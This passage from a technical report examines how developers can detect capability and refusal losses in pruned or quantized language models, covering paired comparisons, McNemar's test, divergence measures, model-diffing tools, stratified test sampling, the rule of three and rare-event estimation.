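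Random pruning left a model that could only guess among three options, and nobody would release it. But the conclusion does not hold for Phi, where magnitude pruning at the same level produced more than twice as many stereotyped answers as Wanda. At 70% pruning, Wanda increased bias in all three models, but perplexity also rose by 63% to 657%, so a developer would have had a warning. It is plausible that Wanda removes weights needed for withholding judgment because web text seldom uses them, but this is untested, since the study did not vary the usage sample.

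### What developers test before release

Published tests of pruned models are often much narrower than those in the research above. vLLM's *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning* documents a tool and gives an example that many developers could follow in their own work. The example measures expert use on 512 general conversations, deletes a quarter or half of the experts in two models, and tests the pruned models on one benchmark, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K.

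| Model | Score kept, 25% of experts deleted | Score kept, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 79.8% | 17.0% |

vLLM warns that pruning may remove experts for topics missing from the usage sample, but the example includes no test on such a topic. The Qwen3 scores look excellent, and they are good evidence about grade-school mathematics. But when Liu and colleagues pruned the same model with REAP using web text, it lost far more of its coding ability than of its mathematics.

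Hobby releases may have even less testing behind them. Myric, in *gpt-oss-78B-pruned-experiment*, deleted the least used third of the experts in each layer of gpt-oss-120b, 43 out of 128, and did no recovery training. The usage sample was fairly broad, with web prose, code and multilingual text. The tests were as follows:

| Test | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 213.65 | 273.36 |
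| Chains of tool calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Five hard coding tasks | not run | 4 solved, 47 of 59 points |

Myric concludes that "tool-calling and coding are untouched". Three successes are weak evidence for this, because a model with a 70% success rate would pass all three trials about a third of the time. The coding result shows that the pruned model can still program, but without a score for the original model, we can't tell whether pruning reduced that ability. The tests did not cover refusal or languages other than English, although the usage sample included multilingual text.

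Myric discounts the 28% rise in perplexity because the smaller gpt-oss-20b has a lower perplexity than the original 120-billion-weight model. That caution is reasonable for gpt-oss models. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues deleted a random quarter of the experts in gpt-oss-20b, perplexity improved from 126 to 41, while accuracy fell from 88.9% to 78.5% on GSM8K and from 76.7% to 33.3% on AIME. They attribute this to training that made the router spread tokens unusually evenly. In Mixtral, which routes tokens more selectively, random pruning raised perplexity from 4.78 to 8.31, as one would expect.

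Research papers usually use more benchmarks, but often of the same kinds. Tseng and colleagues tested 54 combinations of model, usage sample and amount of pruning. Their benchmarks covered mathematics, code, general knowledge, instruction following and software repair, and included PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. None measured refusal of harmful requests, so a developer who copied this selection would have no evidence about refusal.

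### What averages are good for

Aggregate benchmarks remain useful. They take few resources to run, and because many teams use the same ones, a developer can compare a pruned model with published results for other models and methods. They also catch severe damage: a single mathematics test showed that Moonlight had become almost useless with half its experts deleted. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be the only measure a company needs if it uses a model for one narrow task and tests it on that task.

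Developers therefore have good reason to reject a pruned model with a bad average, but much less reason to accept one because its average is good. If they know which capabilities tend to fail together, they can use a few quick tests to detect likely losses in capabilities they haven't tested. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, Wanda, SparseGPT and quantization, and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks in four answer formats. Within a model, the tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage (median correlation 0.90), and the order under compression was similar (0.875).

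This regularity let them predict losses they had not measured. They recorded how quickly each task failed under random damage, then used four tasks, some fragile and some robust, to estimate how badly compression had damaged a model. From this estimate they predicted its accuracy on the other twelve tasks with a median error of 11 to 12 points, compared with 20 to 21 points when they assumed every task declined equally. Failure records from other model families worked almost as well as the model's own.

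An error of 11 points is still too large to detect a modest loss, and the order did not hold reliably for long answers such as code. The experiments also did not test deleting experts, and deletion can reduce performance on one kind of text much more than another, as with Lithuanian.

Within a task, models lost facts with rare answers first. For questions about capital cities, Wang and Bagci found that the answer was more likely to survive if the capital's name was common in a large collection of training text. The frequency of the country's name made little difference. This may explain why Wu and colleagues, who grouped questions by the popularity of their subject, found that obscure facts survived better. A benchmark grouped by subject popularity could therefore show a stable score for obscure subjects while the model loses facts with rare answers.

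## Comparing the pruned model with the original answer by answer

A developer who prunes a model still has the original and can give both models the same prompts. Most tests require an answer key, but this comparison requires only the original's answers, so the developer can use prompts that no benchmark covers, such as logged requests or a few hundred questions in Welsh. The comparison doesn't show whether an answer is correct. It misses a wrong answer that the pruned model repeats from the original, and it counts a corrected answer as a change.

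### Running both models

A careful comparison has five steps. The developer

1. collects prompts and labels each one by kind, such as its language, its subject and whether it is harmful, before seeing any answers;
2. runs both models on every prompt with the same instructions, sampling settings, length limit, software and hardware;
3. runs the original again, to learn how often its answers change without pruning;
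4. sorts the changed outcomes by direction (for example, from refusal to compliance or the reverse) and by kind of prompt;
5. judges the changed answers, or has another model judge them, without knowing which model wrote which.

Skipping the rerun of the original model can make pruning look worse than it is, because some outcomes change even between identical runs. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on 25,282 benchmark questions under identical conditions. About 330 outcomes (1.3%) flipped between right and wrong. Switching to different hardware or software flipped up to 2.8% of outcomes.

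The rerun is most useful when the developer breaks the results down by kind of prompt. If 3% of outcomes change between two runs of the original in both English and Welsh, but pruning changes 4% in English and 15% in Welsh, then pruning has affected the model's Welsh.

A single run of each model is a poor guide to which answers have reliably changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared Llama 3 with its successor, Llama 3.1, by asking each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. A question counted as reliably changed if its share of correct answers changed by more than the estimated measurement error. Comparing one greedy run of each model missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged (25%) were not reliable.

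The 42% is probably too high because a difference of two right answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. If an unchanged model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two right answers about half the time. Repeated runs are still worth doing for rare kinds of request, where the developer has few prompts and each one affects the result more. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question give fairly reliable results.

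### McNemar's test

Imagine that a developer gives 400 harmful prompts to both models and gets these results:

| | Pruned model refuses | Pruned model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 374 | 12 |
| Original complies | 2 | 12 |

The harmful compliance rate has risen from 14 in 400 (3.5%) to 24 in 400 (6%). McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether chance could explain the rise. It uses only the 14 prompts on which the models differ. If pruning had not changed the model's overall tendency to comply, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 12 heads in 14 tosses is

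(91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 106 / 16,384 ≈ 0.0065

where 91, 14 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 12, 13 and 14 heads. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.013.

A developer who kept only the totals, 14 and 24, might treat the two runs as independent samples of 400 prompts. The usual test for two proportions gives a *p* of about 0.10, which most people would not find convincing. That test allows for one model getting harder prompts by chance, which can't have happened here because both models answered the same prompts. Its standard error for the difference is 1.5 points, compared with √14 / 400, or 0.9 points, for the paired test. Potraghloo and colleagues used McNemar's test in their study of refusal with fewer experts.

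Kübler and colleagues applied a one-sided version, which tests only for losses, to 17 altered models or setups. The table shows some of their results. The sparse model had two of every four weights set to zero and was then trained further.

| Change | Flips | Accuracy change (points) | *p*, all benchmarks pooled | *p*, largest single drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
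| Different GPU | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 8-bit floating-point numbers | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 |
| 8-bit weights only | 4.5% | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 |
| Sparse model | 21.0% | −2.59 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same flip rate, but only the fourth shows a real loss of accuracy. The direction of the flips is therefore a better indicator of harm than their number.

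The last column is more relevant to silent loss. The researchers measured how unevenly the flips were split on each benchmark, took the most uneven benchmark, and simulated coin tosses to see how often chance would produce a split as extreme. With 8-bit weights, the pooled result was not significant, but the largest single drop was. A loss confined to one kind of task would look like this, although one such result among 17 could also be luck.

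A developer can do the same for each kind of request, but has to allow for the number of kinds. If there are 20 kinds with 14 flips each, the probability that chance alone splits at least one of them 12 to 2 or worse against the pruned model is 1 − (1 − 0.0065)²⁰, or about 12%. If one kind shows such a split, testing both models on new prompts of that kind would show whether the loss is real.

To save money, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose outcome never changes over ten slightly randomised runs of the original. This would remove nearly half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The rule is suitable for detecting general decline but not lost capabilities, because it drops the questions that the original reliably gets right, including those that test skills it has mastered. Even under ordinary 4-bit quantization, 356 of the 2,472 flips were on questions that this rule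 would have dropped.

### Judging the changed answers

Most changes in free text are harmless rewordings, so the developer needs a rule for what counts as a changed outcome. A program can check whether the final number is the same, the output has the required format, or the answer is in the right language. A person or another language model has to judge whether a refusal has become a harmful answer or medical advice has become worse.

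The judge's mistakes can create false changes. The program that Dhoka and colleagues used to detect refusals found 88% of those that a person had labelled without knowing which model wrote them. If such a program missed 12% of refusals at random, separately for each model, it would report about 39 false changes in each direction among the 374 prompts that both models refused. The 12 real changes for the worse would be hard to distinguish from the false ones. Real errors are less random, since the program tends to miss the same wording in both models' answers, but pruning may also change the wording. A person can read the 90 apparently changed answers in an afternoon, along with a sample of the unchanged ones to see what the program missed.

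The original model's confidence in its answers helps reviewers decide which changes to read first. Rath and Maliakkal, summarising work on quantization by Hua and colleagues, report that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. A change in an answer the original gave with near certainty is therefore stronger evidence of damage than a change in one it gave with low confidence.

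Prompts can also be usefully sorted by features other than rarity. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, trained two older kinds of language model 30 times at each level of pruning and looked for texts on which the pruned and unpruned groups gave different majority answers. These texts tended to be longer and more complex than the rest, and in the document-sorting tasks they appeared in both rare and common classes. The researchers also report that pruning lowered accuracy far more on these texts than on average, but this is partly because they selected texts whose answers had changed.

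### Comparing probabilities

Comparing answers can miss damage that has not yet changed an outcome. A finer comparison looks at the probability that each model gives to every possible next token. If *p*(*v*) is the original's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the pruned model's, two common measures of the difference are

total variation = ½ Σ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

KL divergence = Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

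both summed over all tokens *v*. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is 0 when the models agree and has no upper limit. It becomes very large when the pruned model almost rules out a token that the original considered likely.

The opening of an answer to a harmful request might change like this:

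| First token | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Sure" | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the other tokens keep their individual probabilities, total variation is 0.2 and KL divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.09. The most likely token has changed, so under greedy decoding the answer now begins with "Sure".

Both models need the same preceding text for this comparison. If each wrote its own answer, the texts would soon differ and their tokens would no longer correspond. Under teacher forcing, the original model writes an answer, and the pruned model predicts each token of it from the original's text up to that point. The developer calculates the divergence between the two models' predictions at each position and averages over positions.

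Repeating teacher forcing takes little compute because the original has to run only once. *QDA* (2026), a system for designing quantized models, stores the original's 128 most likely tokens at each position and then runs only the compressed candidates. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, calculate that storing full distributions for a million tokens from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would take about 500 gigabytes, but storing the 60 most likely tokens at each position takes less than half a gigabyte. In some measurements they scored only the answer's tokens, because including the prompt would dilute the result with text the model never has to write.

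Felicio used teacher forcing to test how these measures relate to changed tokens. Across the 802 compressed or disturbed copies, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the mean total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of copies. A mean total variation of 0.02 therefore means that about 2% of tokens have changed. KL divergence has no such simple conversion, so comparing KL figures from different reports can be misleading. The table shows how often each measure was lower for the copy with more changed tokens, among pairs of copies whose rates of change differed by at least 10%.

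| The two copies' measurements come from | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model and the same texts | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| The same model and different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and different texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Average KL is a misleading measure of how many tokens change because, for small disturbances, KL grows with the square of the change in probabilities. If one copy has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, and another has a KL of 1 at one token and 0 at the other 99, both average 0.01. But the first should have about ten times as many changed tokens, because the chance that a token changes grows roughly with the square root of its KL. In mathematical solutions, most of the divergence is concentrated in a few tokens, while in ordinary prose it is spread over many.

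The ratio of 1.05 may not apply to deleted experts. Felicio tested pruning individual weights and whole layers, and checked two mixture-of-experts models, but did not delete experts. The explanation for the ratio assumes that compression disturbs the model's predictions much as random noise would, and deleting an expert that matters mostly for Lithuanian might not disturb them that way.

### What an average divergence hides

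Neither measure shows whether a change is for the worse. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Across all 28, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores (correlation −0.72), but the correlation was zero among the 17 versions closest to the original, which are the ones a developer would seriously consider releasing. In those 17, KL still closely tracked the number of flips (0.94). Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B to a KL of 0.10 in two ways that changed nearly the same share of tokens, but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

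One way to tell whether pruning has made a model better or worse is to compare how well it and the original predict text that people wrote. llama.cpp, a program for running language models, reports how much compression raises or lowers the probability of the correct next token. According to its documentation, roughly equal gains and losses suggest noise, while losses that outweigh gains suggest real damage.

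Mean divergence is an average, like a benchmark score, so it can also hide a rare but serious change. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models kept their usual accuracy as long as mean KL stayed below 0.01. That experiment added random noise to the weights, which spreads the damage widely, but pruning can concentrate it. Suppose 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each have a mean KL of 0.01. If pruning raises the KL of the first token to 3 in two of the answers, and both change from refusal to compliance, the mean rises only to 0.01003. The 99th percentile would not reveal the change either, because 2,000 of the 200,000 tokens lie above it.

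The highest KL values would reveal it. Modular's *logit comparison*, a guide to checking that two implementations of a model agree, recommends reading the maximum KL alongside the average, since a high maximum with a low average points to a large divergence at one position. But almost every compressed model has some high values. In an example from *mlx kld* (2026), a small tool for measuring KL, two 5-bit copies of a Qwen model had means of 0.009 and 0.010 and maxima of 2.0 and 4.1. The maximum alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is safe to release. Ranking the answers by their highest KL and reading those at the top is more useful.

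Averaging KL separately for each kind of prompt helps reveal damage that affects a whole group. If 99% of tokens are English with a mean KL of 0.01 and 1% are Lithuanian with a mean of 0.5, the overall mean is only about 0.015. Separate averages show that the Lithuanian mean is 50 times the English one.

Teacher forcing can hide the loss of a refusal. Suppose the pruned model would have opened with "Sure" where the original wrote "Sorry". Teacher forcing gives it "Sorry" anyway, and from there it will probably predict the rest of the refusal. In a refusal of 100 tokens, the developer would count one changed token, or 1%, even though the pruned model would have given a harmful answer if it had been writing freely. Whenever the opening decides the outcome, the developer should also let both models write their own answers.

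### Automated searches for differences

Sorting prompts by kind finds only the differences that the developer thought to look for. Several recent methods have a language model read pairs of answers and describe how the two models differ. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, divide prompts into groups of related requests and run both models on each group. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference in plain words. Another uses that proposal to guess which model wrote each of a set of new, unlabeled answers. The method keeps the proposals that make these guesses reliably better than chance, using a statistical test adjusted for the number of proposals tested.

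To check the method, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to adopt each of 36 personalities. The method identified the right personality in every run, even though it used only prompts written for other personalities. It also found side effects in models altered with other researchers' techniques. For example, after ten facts in Llama-3-8B were edited, including some about places such as Albania's capital, the model tended to drift into talking about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. Each proposed difference cost about nine cents to generate and test.

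Their third case is the closest to pruning. Earlier researchers had trained Llama-2-7B to forget Harry Potter, and the method compared this model with the original. It confirmed no differences on 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. On 50 groups of text-completion prompts about people and other subjects, it confirmed about ten differences, mainly incomplete, vague or incorrect answers. A developer who used only the personality and values prompts would have concluded that the removal had no side effects.

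*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) indicates how rare a difference such methods can find. The researchers used 1,000 real user prompts to test a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice. Their method detected the harmful advice, although this difference appeared on only 3.4% of new prompts. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would still contain about 34 examples, whereas a change that affected one prompt in 1,000 would leave a single example, too few to form a pattern. A version of the method based on KL divergence found mainly formatting differences, so the tokens on which two models disagree most are often unimportant.

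In the same study, the researchers also compared an ordinary Gemma model with one trained to assume that the user is a woman. The method detected shorter and less detailed answers but missed the assumption entirely, because few of the prompts were likely to bring it out and the model never stated it.

Other tools compare models in finer detail than whole answers. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, search for small groups of words in context that one model predicts better than another, such as "were" in "if you were". Average perplexity cannot show these differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the models' internal features to suggest differences that nobody has thought to test, and presents the method as a first step before proper validation. None of these studies tested a model with deleted experts.

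However the developer compares the models, agreement on the prompts tried is no evidence that they would agree on very different ones. Pruning on English parliamentary text removed Qwen3's ability to use Lithuanian, and even thousands of English questions would not have revealed the loss.

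## Finding test cases for rare behaviour and deciding how many are needed

Comparing the pruned model with the original reveals a loss only if some prompt brings it out. The prompts may fail to do so because few requests call for the capability, or because the model fails only occasionally when one does. If a type of request makes up a share *p* of traffic and the model fails on a fraction *f* of those requests, failures make up *pf* of all traffic. Very different problems can have the same product, as in these invented cases:

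| Problem | Share of requests | Failure rate on them | Failures per 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions in Welsh get wrong answers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 50 |
| Summaries end in endless repetition | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |

Sampling random traffic is a poor way to find the Welsh problem. If a type of request occurs once in 100,000, the formula for absence gives only about a 10% chance that a sample of 10,000 requests contains one, and collecting 300 examples would take about 30 million requests. But a Welsh speaker can write 20 questions of that type in an afternoon. If the model fails on half of all such questions, it has about a one in a million chance of passing all 20.

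Summary requests are easy to collect, but the developer needs to test about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty summary.

### Collecting rare requests

A developer can start by listing what the model should be able to do and what it should refuse, then rank the items by how much harm one failure would cause. The numbers below are again invented.

| Kind of request | Requests per million | Harm of one failure | Expected number in 1,000 random requests |
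|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an email | 50,000 | 1 | 50 |
| Bus times in Welsh | 100 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Signs of a drug overdose | 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

A random sample would include about 50 tests on emails and almost certainly none on overdoses, although losing the overdose advice completely would do twice as much total harm. Ranking by harm also does not rely on logged frequencies, which are least reliable for rare requests. The inventory can include capabilities that other pruned models have lost, such as less common languages, tool use over several turns, output formats and refusals of adversarially worded requests.

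The developer can then divide the prompts into groups, called strata, and test a fixed number from each. Suppose there are 900 tests to spend on three strata:

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Tests in a random sample | Tests in a stratified sample | Failures in the stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 99% | 891 | 300 | 3 (1%) |
| Lithuanian | 0.9% | 8 | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Harmful requests | 0.1% | 1 | 300 | 15 (5%) |

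The stratified sample measures all three failure rates reasonably well, while the random one would give almost no information about harmful requests. The stratified sample's raw average of 15.3% overstates failures in real traffic, but weighting each rate by that request type's share of traffic gives a corrected rate of 0.99 × 1% + 0.009 × 40% + 0.001 × 5%, or about 1.4%.

The strata don't all need the same number of tests. *CASPER* (2026) describes a method for retesting systems built on language models after the model changes. The method learns to predict failures from the old version's results, ranks groups of test cases by expected impact, and runs a few representative cases on the new version to check how the failure rate has changed. Its test cases involve software repair, but a developer could test a pruned model in similar stages, first running a few prompts from every stratum and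 then more from those with early failures. The second stage needs new prompts because a stratum's high failure rate in the first stage may have been due to chance.

Complaints, bug reports and incident records add requests that nobody thought to put in the inventory. Bugs the developer has already fixed are worth retesting, since a pruned model might lose the fix but keep the general skill. Like logs, complaints and reports probably underrepresent users who gave up on the product.

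Each case also needs several wordings. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to defeat the safety training, and estimated how likely each wording was to get a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Picking the worst of 25 accounts for part of this difference, and the brute-force check of 10,000 answers per request was too small to confirm an estimate as low as one in a million. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers in fewer attempts.

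Variants of a test case can also help when there is no answer key. If changing the names in a medical question doesn't alter its meaning, the advice should stay the same. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing, and *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes it as the standard approach when nobody can specify the right output.

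### Using the pruning record to choose tests

An inventory covers only what people think of, but the developer also knows which parts the pruning deletes. The developer could run a broad collection of text through the original model, find the inputs that rely most on those parts, and test the pruned model on those inputs first. This method does not seem to have been published for pruned language models, so it still needs testing.

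Related methods exist in software testing and neural network research. After programmers edit a program, regression test selection traces which code each existing test depends on and picks the tests that the edit could affect. For neural networks, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) credits DeepXplore with introducing neuron coverage, which measures how many of a network's neurons a set of tests activates. DFLARE, the method in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021), searches for images that a compressed classifier labels differently from the original model.

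For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer would

1. collect text much broader than the usage sample, including answers written by the original model;
2. run it through the original and record the chosen experts and their gate weights for every token;
3. score each input by how much it relied on the experts marked for deletion;
4. run both models on the highest-scoring inputs of each kind, along with some random inputs that also reach those experts.

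The simplest score is a share of gate weight:

reliance = (Σ *g*ⱼ(*x*) over deleted experts) / (Σ *g*ⱼ(*x*) over all chosen experts)

with both sums taken over all the input's tokens and all layers. Multiplying each gate weight by the norm of the expert's output would bring the score closer to the actual damage. It would still omit the effect of rerouting, which Liu and colleagues separate from the lost contribution in their analysis of pruning scores. The same approach works for neurons, which matters for methods such as RAMPr, from Zhou and colleagues, that remove neurons inside experts.

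The random inputs in step 4 keep the list from being made up of unusual cases. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) similarly uses random examples when it asks a language model to describe what an internal feature responds to. It gives the model the five strongest examples and five random ones, and describes the random ones as less biased.

An average over the whole input can obscure a single important token, such as the first word of a refusal. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) distinguishes tokens by whether all, some or none of their originally chosen experts remain after pruning. If a developer deleted 64 of 128 experts in a layer at random, a token that uses eight of them would lose all eight only about 0.3% of the time. An input where this happens often, or at the start of the answer, is worth testing even if its average reliance is ordinary.

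The Lithuanian results suggest that the method could work. The experts that Rasymas and Kvedaras chose to remove based on English samples had received a larger share of the routing for Lithuanian than for English, so ranking by reliance would have put Lithuanian first. The ranking would not have shown how serious the loss was, since the two languages differed far more in lost accuracy than in routing.

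The method needs only one run of the original model. The developer can then score any number of possible cuts without making them. If the pruned model already exists and the text is short enough to run through both models, comparing their predictions directly measures the damage better.

### What the pruning record misses

Regression test selection for ordinary software can be safe, meaning that it skips only tests that the edit cannot affect. A pruning record does not provide this guarantee. In a model with 48 layers that uses eight experts per token in each layer, each token involves 384 choices of expert. Even if the deleted experts received only 1% of these choices, spread at random, about 98% of tokens would use at least one deleted expert.

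A model may also rely on an expert whose loss wouldn't matter. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) examined five layers in each of three mixture-of-experts models. At 200 token positions per layer, they ranked the experts in use by a given measure, switched off the highest-ranked and then the lowest-ranked, and compared how much harder the next token became to predict. None of the four measures averaged over a body of text, including frequency and output norm, reliably identified the more important expert. The gate weight on the token itself, which the proposed reliance score uses, predicted which expert mattered more only in the last layer of OLMoE, and only weakly.

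Engmann and colleagues found that switching off seven of the eight chosen experts in OLMoE's earlier layers barely changed the average prediction. They changed one layer at one position at a time, while pruning removes experts from every layer for every token, so small effects could add up. Still, many inputs with high reliance on the removed experts will probably be undamaged.

Pruning can cause very different amounts of damage even when the removed experts handled similar shares of the routing. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports two cases in which pruning by frequency removed experts that had handled 11.4% and 10.9% of the routing. The first pruned model scored 0.814 on its task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second scored 0.330 and all its outputs were unreadable, a failure nobody would overlook.

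The method is weakest for behaviour spread over many parts. Suppose refusal depends a little on every expert and pruning deletes a quarter of them. Harmful requests would then have about the same reliance as any other text, even if refusal had weakened. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) measures this spread by counting how many experts, across all layers, are needed to account for 80% of the total importance score. If the count is high for harmful requests, the developer should rely more on the inventory.

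The text collection may also lack the inputs that matter. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives an example from research on what activates a model's internal features. The 45 stored examples for one feature mostly showed the English word "the". Testing the whole vocabulary in short templates found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of them in the stored examples. These tokens, along with related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, showed that the feature responded to expressions of place. A developer could probe the deleted experts in the same way.

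### The rule of three

Suppose that the pruned model passes 300 tests of one kind without a failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that fails occasionally can get through 300 tests by luck. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

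*f* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The same equation gives the number of trials needed to catch a given failure rate:

| True failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A handful of tests is enough to detect that a capability has mostly disappeared, and large numbers are needed only to detect occasional failures. If one trial fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials. The developer has to choose the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes the bound too low.

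The rule assumes independent trials drawn from the kind of request the claim covers. Three hundred sampled answers to one prompt bound the failure rate on that prompt only, and under greedy decoding they are a single trial repeated. If the 300 prompts are 25 paraphrases each of 12 questions, and the model passes or fails a question whatever its wording, there are only 12 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 22%. Even with 300 independent trials, a judge that misses half the failures doubles the bound to 2%.

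Prompts chosen for their high reliance on deleted parts are deliberately unrepresentative. A failure on one of them is real, but their failure rate does not apply to ordinary traffic. Finding no failures also does not show whether the pruned model has changed from the original model. To test for a change, the developer needs a paired comparison such as McNemar's test.

### Testing many capabilities at once

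As with flips, testing more capabilities makes it more likely that at least one result will be misleading by chance. If 20 capabilities each have a true failure rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests it is given. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one capability does so is about 64%.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of capabilities. It works even if capabilities tend to fail together, because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. With *K* capabilities, the equation becomes (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05/*K*, and the bound becomes ln(*K*/0.05)/*n*.

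| Capabilities | Bound after *n* clean trials each | Trials each for a 1% bound | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 300 |
| 20 | 6.0/*n* | 600 | 12,000 |
| 200 | 8.3/*n* | 830 | 166,000 |

The number of trials per capability grows slowly, but the total soon becomes expensive, which is another reason to rank the inventory by harm.

The same correction limits false alarms when a developer looks for capabilities that have changed. Engmann and colleagues made 20 comparisons per model, so they required a *p* below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, instead of 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. *TEXAS* (2026) uses it to find experts that run more often when a model solves a task than when it fails. The procedure sorts the *m* values of *p* from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × *i*/*m*, where *i* is its place in the order, and counts every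 result up to that point as a finding. Under the procedure's usual assumptions, at most about 5% of these findings will be false on average. This is good enough for choosing which capabilities to retest, but not for claiming that every capability is within a limit.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Several methods try to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer trials. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this rare event estimation and distinguishes it from exploration, which studies what the rare outputs are like. The studies below tested ordinary models, but a developer could apply their methods to a model before and after pruning and compare the results.

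Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran an early test of such methods. They fed random strings of tokens to very small models with one, two or four layers and asked how often the model's top prediction would be a particular token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method had only 65,536 runs.

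Two of their methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered source *q* that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the alteration:

*f* = average over samples from *q* of (*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × (1 if *x* gives the rare output, otherwise 0)

Here *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities of input *x* under the real and altered sources. If the altered source makes an input 1,000 times as likely, that input counts as a thousandth of a case. A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded internal representation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, rather than searching for inputs. With this method, 65,536 recordings would give 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did best and QLD came second, but the tests used inputs with independent tokens and outputs of one token, which are very different from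 real requests and answers.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) rated importance sampling less favourably on the same test. For the rarest tokens, it often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which a developer could not do in practice. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu added a method that breaks a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones, much as a one-in-a-million chance is six successive one-in-ten chances. It was less biased than QLD but more erratic from token to token. It generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, while QLD did better when underestimates were penalised much more. For a dangerous failure, a developer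 may sensibly prefer a method that overestimates.

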